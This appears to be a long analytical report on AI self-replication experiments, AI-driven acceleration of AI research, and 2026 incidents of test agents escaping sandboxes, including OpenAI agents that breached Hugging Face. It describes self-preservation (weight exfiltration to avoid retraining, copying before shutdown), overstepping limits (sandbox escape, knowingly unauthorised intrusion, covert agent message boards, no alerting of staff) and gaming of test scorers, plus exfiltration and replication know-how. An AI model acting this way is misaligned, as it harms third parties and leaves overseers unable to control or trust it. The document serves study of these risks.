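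In April 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, published a benchmark called RepliBench. Its 20 families of tasks covered obtaining resources, exfiltrating model weights, installing copies and keeping them running. In 15 of the 20 families, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, as Air, Volkov and colleagues report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). This standard is lenient, since a model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts would meet it. AISI concluded that the models it tested were not yet a credible threat. They still had trouble passing identity checks and setting up lasting copies.

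AISI later reported that measured capability on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. RepliBench scored its tasks separately, so 60% isn't the chance of completing a whole replication. If a system had an independent 60% chance of succeeding at each of four stages, it would get through all four about 13% of the time. It would do better if it could retry after a failure, which in the real world depends on whether anyone noticed the first attempt.

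### Installing a copy on an available machine

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the installation stage from start to finish in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They told two agents to replicate themselves and did not intervene further. The agent built on Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion weights) produced a separate running copy in five of ten trials, and the agent built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (72 billion weights) did so in nine of ten. With so few trials, the 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap, at roughly 24% to 76% and 60% to 98%.

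Some of the failures were basic. In three trials, the Llama agent did not work out how to replicate, for example because it did not identify that the copy needed a running language model. In another, an agent could not start its copy, identified a conflict between programs as a possible cause, and shut down its own model, which ended the attempt.

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues extended the test to 32 systems, with ten trials each. Eleven copied themselves at least once, including one with about 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% at 14 billion weights to 70% at 123 billion.

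These results appeared to contradict those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested stronger models and found minimal risk. Part of the difference may come from the agent program around the model. The Fudan team wrote one that made the model plan several steps ahead and state what was still missing. The team complained that the companies had not described their own programs in enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests.

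The conditions were also very easy. Under the Fudan definition, an AI system replicates itself if it creates a working copy on a device "which it has access to". In most of the 2024 experiments, that device was the computer the agent was already using, with the model's files in its working folder and enough hardware to run two copies at once. Nobody was defending the machine, and the agent didn't have to pay for anything. Air and colleagues likewise criticize earlier work for giving agents access to the target from the start. The Fudan papers are good evidence that, by early 2025, models that anyone can download could install themselves. But it was premature to announce that AI systems had crossed a "red line", because the experiments left out most of what would make replication hard to stop.

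### Breaking into another machine

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, added the stage of obtaining hardware. In its study, published in May 2026, an agent had to take control of a second computer, move a model's weights and an agent program there, and start a copy that answered questions. The whole project took more than 1,000 runs. These are the results for seven of the models against the first target, leaving out runs in which the model refused the task:

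| Model | Runs | Took control of the target | Moved the weights | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 56% | 33% |

OpenAI's GPT-5 produced no working copies in 47 runs, and GPT-5.4 produced 12 in 36.

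Only the Qwen models copied their own weights. The weights of the Claude and GPT models stay on their developers' servers, so those models installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it can break into a computer and set up a model it was given.

The Claude models struggled mainly with the steps after breaking in. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, took control of the target every time but usually failed to move the weights. Opus 4.5 usually moved them but then failed to get the copy running. Opus 4.6, released nine months after Opus 4, could do both.

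Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring ability, but it raises the success rates. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82. If refusals count as failures, Qwen3.5-122B's success rate falls from 19% to 7% and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 15%. Refusals offer little protection once a model's weights are published, because anyone who has them can train the model to stop refusing.

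Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs against the second target and 6% against the third, though the researchers usually saved a successful copy and restarted the experiment from it. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India without further help, in three steps that took 2 hours and 41 minutes. One completed chain isn't enough to establish how often this would happen.

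The targets were far easier than most real ones. Each had one simple flaw and none of the defences that companies normally use, and the instructions named the machine to attack. Outside the test, an agent would have to find reachable, badly protected machines with enough graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that usually run AI models. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test it at scale. In the equation R = n × s, they measured s for a target that somebody had already found.

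### Running copies on weaker hardware

An AI-driven worm may not need a full set of weights on every machine. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that runs a published language model on the machines it takes over and uses the model to work out how to attack the next one. In fifteen week-long experiments on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm spread to an average of 20.4, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). It copied itself through as many as seven generations.

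Those 20.4 machines were not necessarily independent AI systems, because captured machines with GPUs could do the reasoning for copies elsewhere. Defenders who clean the GPU machines may therefore also disable the copies that depend on them. The network was also deliberately vulnerable, and the worm used no special measures to avoid detection.

Anthropic's red team, which looks for dangerous uses of AI models, then tested cheaper equipment. Zhou and Freeman found that a model with 9 billion weights could get a model running on eight of nine types of hardware (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, 2026). Cybernews reported that 15 inexpensive Android TV boxes together ran a relatively large model, though slowly (*Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*).

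Models with up to 30 billion weights completed many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger model with published weights, and stronger models completed the whole sequence. The test was simplified, with some security steps removed, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. A model that matched GLM-5.2 in the simplified test could still fail against devices with their security in place.

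Cybernews reported in 2025 on Kimwolf, a network of more than 1.8 million hijacked Android devices. If 15 cheap devices like these are enough to run one slow copy of an AI system, the network could in principle hold 120,000 copies. The real number would be lower, since the devices are scattered across many homes and some are always switched off.

### Moving the weights

A model whose weights are still secret has to get them out of its developer's computers before any of this can begin. The time this takes is easy to calculate. A byte is 8 bits, so

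time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

One terabyte, a plausible size for a large frontier model, is 8 trillion bits. Transferring it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit a second. The table compares a model of this size with Qwen3.5-122B, which is 119 gigabytes, and with a model of 9 billion weights stored at two bytes each.

| Size | 1 gigabit a second | 10 megabits a second | 1 megabit a second |
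|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 93 days |
| 119 gigabytes | 16 minutes | 26 hours | 11 days |
| 18 gigabytes | 2.4 minutes | 4 hours | 40 hours |

Limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold a model's weights gives security staff more time to notice a copy being taken. A transfer that could finish overnight at full speed would take weeks under a tight limit. Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025, when it introduced stricter security for Claude Opus 4. They were meant mainly to stop human thieves, but they would also slow a model trying to copy itself out. Anthropic said it expected eventually to set the limits low enough that even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected.

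A limit can also coexist with a public service, because text takes up little data. A service that writes a million tokens (short pieces of words) a second, at about four bytes each, sends out 4 megabytes a second. Even if all of that were secretly weights, sending a terabyte would take nearly three days, and customers would notice that their answers were nonsense. If only 1% of the output carried weights, the transfer would take more than nine months.

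The protection depends on file size, though. Storing each weight in a quarter of the space usually makes a model somewhat worse, but the model can then be copied out in a quarter of the time. Air and colleagues suggest that a capable system might also train a smaller model to imitate it, or use a different model altogether. Limiting one connection also doesn't help if another is left open, such as a fast link that staff use to move models between data centres.

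For a developer worried only about copying, a narrow connection therefore gives much of the benefit of disconnection, as long as somebody watches it. Disconnection removes the need for watching, but neither measure helps with weights that are already public. In a minority of Palisade's successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from a public website instead of transferring them from its own machine.

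### Paying for copies

An AI copy running on rented hardware has to earn enough to pay the rent. Air and colleagues estimate that a machine that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. A machine for Qwen3.5-122B costs about $120 to $192 a day. A copy that earns twice its rent can pay for a second copy, and if each new copy earns as much, the number of copies can keep doubling.

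METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) found no decisive barrier to rogue AI agents reaching a very large population. For example, METR estimated that they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market for business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. They also wouldn't depend on data-centre chips for long, because they could run on graphics cards sold for gaming.

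At the rents above, every $100 million a year would keep roughly 6,000 to 11,000 copies of Qwen3.6-27B running. METR's example would therefore support a sizeable population, but the 5% is an assumption about what the agents might eventually achieve. The first copy has no customers, no accomplices and no bank account in its own name, and it has to pass the kind of identity checks that models struggled with in RepliBench. Other criminals can also use AI models for fraud without having to hide the models, which would reduce what a rogue copy could earn. Neither the Fudan nor the Palisade experiments required an agent to earn anything.

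An agent that steals computing power doesn't have to rent it. Guan and colleagues point out that their worm runs on stolen computing power, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing. But the owner of a hijacked machine may notice that it has slowed down and can then clean or unplug it, so an agent on stolen hardware is probably easier to remove than one that rents.

### Removing copies

The usual reply to METR is that defenders would find and remove the copies. Cloud companies can close accounts, banks can freeze payments and internet providers can cut off infected homes. METR considered this and thought the authorities probably couldn't easily shut down a large, organised population of copies spread over many hidden clusters. That depends on the agents hiding competently, and the models in these tests often failed at simpler tasks. One careless copy could also expose others if they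 shared accounts or contacted each other. But defenders would have to find every copy, because a single survivor may be enough to start again.

AI copies could at first spread faster than defenders detect them. Palisade's replications took 30 to 60 minutes each, while the median company takes ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a figure from the security firm Mandiant that Air and colleagues cite. A population that doubled every hour would pass a million in 20 hours, but that is implausible because each copy needs a powerful server. The copies would run out of suitable machines long before the tenth day. For fast replicators, the number of badly protected machines therefore matters more than how quickly defenders respond, and owners can reduce that number in advance by fixing known flaws.

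The speed of removal matters much more for slow replicators on home devices, which Zhou and Freeman expect to take days to double in number. For comparison, they cite Mirai, an earlier network of hijacked home devices. According to NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days when internet providers quarantined infected homes, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customers.

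At a constant removal rate, those figures mean that half the infections disappear every 3.8 days with quarantine and every 7.2 days without it. A population shrinks if it loses half its members faster than it can double, so a replicator with a doubling time of five days would die out with quarantine and keep growing without it. This comparison is rough, because an AI system might adapt to the clean-up in ways that Mirai could not, and a cleaned device can be infected again. Still, it suggests that ordinary measures by internet providers could determine whether a replicator keeps spreading. Zhou and Freeman also want manufacturers to ship devices with better security settings, and suggest preparing for a world where such replicators "are here to stay".

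### Whether systems try, and cases outside tests

The ability to replicate is dangerous only if a system uses it, either on its own initiative or because somebody tells it to. The drives Omohundro described would give a system its own reason to replicate. AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests, although the measured ability rose.

AI systems have tried to copy themselves in situations that researchers specially designed. After training on documents which said that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, Claude 3 Opus took an opportunity to move its weights off the developer's servers in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the comparison group (Greenblatt et al., 2024). The 2025 Fudan study describes agents that noticed a planned shutdown while working on something else and copied themselves first, without being told to. In the 2024 Fudan study,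 the researchers had added code that told the agent to replicate before it was killed, so its results don't show what an agent would do unprompted.

Air and colleagues consider both a system that acts on its own and a person who deliberately releases a replicating agent. The person's task is easier, because published weights remove the first stage and the person can supply money and choose targets. Keeping a frontier model offline would not prevent such a release.

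Developers' rules now put less emphasis on replication. Anthropic's safety policy originally listed autonomous replication as a reason to require stricter safeguards. A 2024 revision reduced it to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version dropped it from the policy's thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so a high score no longer delays a release.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that an AI system has copied itself outside a test. AI agents did break into real organisations that year, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes unauthorised access rather than a model installing copies of itself. In October, Zhou and Freeman wrote that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator", and Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* stresses that their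 tests did not show an AI system spreading across real household devices. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less new than it seems.

The lack of a confirmed case is fairly good evidence that no fast, conspicuous self-copying AI system has spread widely. It is much weaker evidence against the spread of a slow one, because few people check what software is running on devices such as their television boxes.

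## 2025 to 2026: how fast AI is improving AI, and whether the internet matters to it

An AI system can help build a better one without leaving its developer's computers, though it has to leave them to spread. By 2026, agents were helping to build AI systems every day at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies published figures on this work, and METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic estimating how much difference it made.

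### The loop as it exists

Many agents and many people share the work of improving AI, whereas Good imagined a machine that designs its own successor. To produce a better model, OpenAI's researchers have to think of an improvement, write tests to judge it, build software to try it at scale, watch the training for bugs and unsafe behaviour, and combine the ideas that worked in one large training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that agents did more of every kind of research activity in August than in January, though high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output. It also reports that people still set the company's research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model.

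The finished model then helps develop the next one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this process doesn't require a program to rewrite itself. The process is recursive when the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for further gains. A growing amount of work done by AI doesn't prove that this is happening, because agents could write most of a company's code without speeding up progress if the researchers were waiting for chips.

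### What the companies count

Public tests measure what a model can do, but only evidence from inside a company can show whether the model speeds up AI development, as Anthropic argued in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*.

In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings, and they may be poor judges of how much a project owed to a person's early decision or a remark in a meeting. The index also doesn't measure how fast the work goes. If Claude replaced people one for one, the share would rise to 100% without any acceleration.

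OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were putting in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. That figure includes time spent on hopeless ideas, and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that it measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

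In November, the follow-up to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents worked without human intervention, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

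Success rates varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run and 72% of technical questions, but only 25% of assignments to write software for running finished models. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The improvement would look larger than it is if they learned to give agents only suitable work, and smaller if they began delegating vaguer and harder work.

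OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with every main idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers working on pretraining (the early stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text) described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These are recollections from a small group, but they suggest that people still made most of the decisions about what to try in late 2026.

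### Whether progress has doubled

In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, it also said it had found no sustained doubling. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

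The private version of the August report was less certain. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought the estimate more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

METR published its own findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as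 it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

That result depends on the choice of data. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggests the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

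OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. Its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the original index, puts progress since late 2024 at 14 points a year, as the technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, although the comparison mixes two versions of the index and two periods.

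More money and staff could also cause a faster rise. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October. If the contributions are additive, AI produced 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration, and left open how much AI had contributed.

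Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model reported a far higher figure, about 12 times the productivity they would have without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR collected these estimates from interviews and informal polls, and people tend to be poor at judging how much time they have saved.

Yet even if the twelvefold gain is accurate, overall progress might only double. If AI makes half of the work twelve times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job takes about 54% as long, a 1.85-fold speed-up. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic says it has met a textbook case. Human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

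Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR reported no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made checking harder. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Disclosure does carry that risk, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement for the most important claims.

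In January 2026, *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had warned that evidence on automated AI research depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR had better access, but only because Anthropic had invited it.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

The pace of AI progress could double without starting an explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether progress would keep accelerating if people stopped adding researchers and chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. This corresponds to an exponent above 1 in the growth model described earlier.

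Their test follows one extra point on the capabilities index around the loop:

1. A model that is one point better raises the company's effective research effort by some percentage, e.
2. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient, so that the same computing power trains a better model. Both effort and efficiency have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1% more effort eventually yields 1% more efficiency.
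3. Each 1% gain in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points.

The acceleration sustains itself if the original point leads to at least one more. That requires e × 0.065 to be at least 1, so e has to be at least about 15%.

To estimate the actual value, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. They think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit, so the true value is likely lower.

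At 9%, one extra point leads to about 0.6 of another, which leads to about a third of a point, and so on, with the total approaching 2.4 points. AI can therefore more than double the effect of new chips and staff, but progress would still slow if they stopped coming. METR's estimate and the one by Cunningham and colleagues don't contradict each other.

The margin is small, though. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, not threefold. With that figure and the same growth in effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, and counting that growth raises the threshold.

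They also expect e to be rising, because recent models have helped researchers far more than early ones did. METR's polls fit this, since the reported twelvefold gain was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. A doubling would meet the 15% threshold only if the newer model was no more than about five points ahead, the staff's estimates were right, and their extra productivity translated fully into research effort. The evidence suggests that the loop has strengthened but was probably still below the threshold in 2026, though nobody has measured the gap well.

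Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be short or narrow. If a piece of software already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. AI may also improve quickly at tasks whose answers a program can check, such as making an algorithm faster, but more slowly at others.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that an intelligence explosion is close. METR's best-known chart shows the length of tasks that AI systems can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Claude Mythos Preview completed tasks of about four hours at 80% success on METR's tests in early 2026. Naam uses the companies' data on real work to calculate lengths of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, and nine minutes at Google. Projections from newer capability scores are 33 and 41 times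 as long as these figures, respectively.

Naam is right that real research is messier than a test, but the comparison depends heavily on requiring 80% success. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so with a 50% standard the figure would be roughly two hours. A researcher running several agents at once can discard the failures if they are easy to spot. Unreliable agents can therefore speed up research long before they can do it unsupervised.

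Naam's finding on growth is stronger evidence against the fast forecasts. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could handle at 80% success grew much more slowly than those forecasts predicted. A hundredfold gap would take only seven doublings to close, but he finds that the gap is widening.

### What the loop needs from the internet

None of these measurements isolates the effect of internet access, but the inputs to the loop give some indication of what would happen without it.

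| Input | Main source | What a live public connection adds |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The developer's own or rented data centres | Very little, since private links can join the sites |
| Code | Internal code and stored copies of public software | Prompt updates |
| Data | Stored web pages, purchased material, output from other models | Newer pages and sites that respond |
| Experiments | Runs on the developer's computers | Practice and tests on real websites |
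| Staff decisions | Researchers and managers | Nothing that requires the model itself to be online |
| Money | Investors and customers | Sales, which need the released model online but not the one in training |

Most of these inputs do not involve the public internet, and for several of the rest, the developer needs a connection but the AI system does not. An ordinary program can collect web pages, which staff can check and then copy into an isolated cluster. A company can also read its rivals' papers on one network and run its research agents on another.

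This makes a strong case that keeping AI systems off the internet would barely slow the loop of AI improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues discuss five possible bottlenecks: human researchers, data, and the computing power for experiments, for running agents and for training. A stored copy of the internet can supply much of the data. The tasks that agents already do well, such as monitoring training runs and troubleshooting internal systems, depend mainly on the company's own records. A system also wouldn't need to steal hardware while its developer supplied so much. By October, OpenAI's median researcher was using agents at a rate of $2,400 a day at list prices.

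Data is the first reason to think the internet does matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of web text and material made for the later stages of training. Reinforcement learning also needs practice environments, and without the live web the developer has to build more of them itself. OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 29% of assignments to create environments for training and testing, so people would have to do much of this work.

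How much disconnection slows development depends on how much of the work uses the live web. If those tasks take up 10% of a six-month development cycle, and disconnection makes them take three times as long, the cycle lasts 7.2 months. If they take up half of the cycle, it lasts a year. No developer has published the real share. OpenAI's return to training without live access suggests that the share is small, or at least that the company found a substitute it considers good enough.

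Keeping a model offline is most likely to weaken its skill at tasks such as booking flights and filling in badly designed forms, which agents learn by practising on live sites. Improving an algorithm requires coding, mathematics and running experiments, which a model can practise entirely inside a data centre. Disconnection could therefore make a model noticeably less useful to customers while barely reducing its contribution to AI research.

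OpenAI has some evidence of what happens when a developer tightens its controls. On 20 July 2026, after a security incident, it shut down a service that it used to run training environments, then restored it with significant additional restrictions. The computing power going to reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams reorganised their work. But OpenAI had also paused some of that training for two weeks, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the restrictions alone.

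The restrictions that followed in August were easier to interpret. On 7 August, OpenAI required researchers to run Astra only in more secure environments. Over the next week, in the workloads OpenAI analysed, computing power used by Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while that used by other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by about 2%.

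OpenAI took this as a sign that researchers had moved some of their work to other models. The work they moved may have been less valuable, so progress could have slowed by more than 2%. But if disconnection makes one model inconvenient to use, its developer will probably use the chips for something else, possibly research on the next model.

### Limits that act on speed

A limit on computing power would affect the loop more directly, because agents, experiments and training runs all need chips. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's people or 30% of its computing power. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that staff would rather lose a given percentage of their colleagues than the same percentage of their computing power.

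The limit would have to cover more than large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing power for final training runs and 90% for experiments. A cap on the size of final runs alone could leave most of the research unrestricted. If the cap covered only certain models, researchers could switch to other models, as they did in August.

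A fixed cap would also weaken over time. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the same chips can do the work of three times as many after one year and nine times as many after two. To fully offset these gains, the cap would have to shrink by two-thirds each year. But efficiency might improve more slowly under a cap, because some of the best methods work only at large scale and researchers need large experiments to find them.

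Developers could instead agree on a pace. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. In June, Anthropic had proposed a system that would let companies in several countries verify each other's slowdown or pause. It argued that one company pausing alone would mainly change who leads. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for industry-wide pacing in September and later set out what he thought legislation should include, according to a round-up by Mowshowitz in early December.

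An agreement needs a measure that companies can't easily get around. OpenAI proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and published its own results. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz welcomes the idea but objects that it covers only pretraining and that scores vary with how a model divides up text. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, scored about the same. A speed limit based on perplexity would have permitted nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between, because most of it came from training after pretraining.

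A required human review of each new model would limit speed in a different way. In a six-month cycle, a two-week review adds little time. If AI cuts the rest of the cycle to two weeks, the review takes up half of it, and however fast the AI becomes, no cycle can take less than two weeks. Ord showed that an explosion to infinity would require endlessly shrinking cycles, which this minimum would prevent. The review would also give people a regular opportunity to stop. But a company in a race gains the most from shortening the review just when it has become the slowest step.

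## April to September 2026: AI agents reach systems they were meant to be kept from

A pause for review works only if the barriers around an AI system hold in the meantime. Between April and September 2026, agents in training or testing repeatedly acted on outside systems that their operators had not authorised them to touch. Of the four cases that became well known, none involved an air gap, and the agents had to get past a working barrier to reach the internet in only two.

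### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each task in the test asks an agent to use a specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string, called the flag. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to find out how much the models could do. The main model involved was an internal research model that the company never intended to release.

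Each agent worked in a sandbox with no internet access and no contact with the other agents. Software enforced this separation. The sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service had its own internet connection for downloading them. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service and got online.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the problem had started during training. On 8 May an agent given a spreadsheet task could not open the online files it needed, so it tried to reach the internet through the package service. It failed, but on 12 May another agent used the service to leave a note asking for a missing file. By 26 May such notes had become a message board, and agents had found a way onto the internet.

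Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' activity took down the package service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents regained internet access the next day.

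OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected the intrusion to its agents, 12 days after they regained internet access and 55 days after they first had it in training.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and took a limited amount of internal data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the test and at first denied the sandboxes all outgoing network access. It then locked away the research model's weights.

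### Why the agents attacked

Early accounts made the attack sound like ordinary cheating. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. It quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

A month later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) described a stranger motive. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning about what to do next. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

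Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to exploit could not get them the flag. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident.

Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how they had obtained each flag, so they could have submitted the flags and received full marks. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and expected such a check, so they spent days looking for a way to fool it and searched Hugging Face for clues about it.

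METR had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Infrastructure or credentials for shared use | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
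| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60% of them, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%.

The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that its task was impossible and that other agents were taking part, then concluded, "We should continue." A few refused to join, and others limited what they did. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

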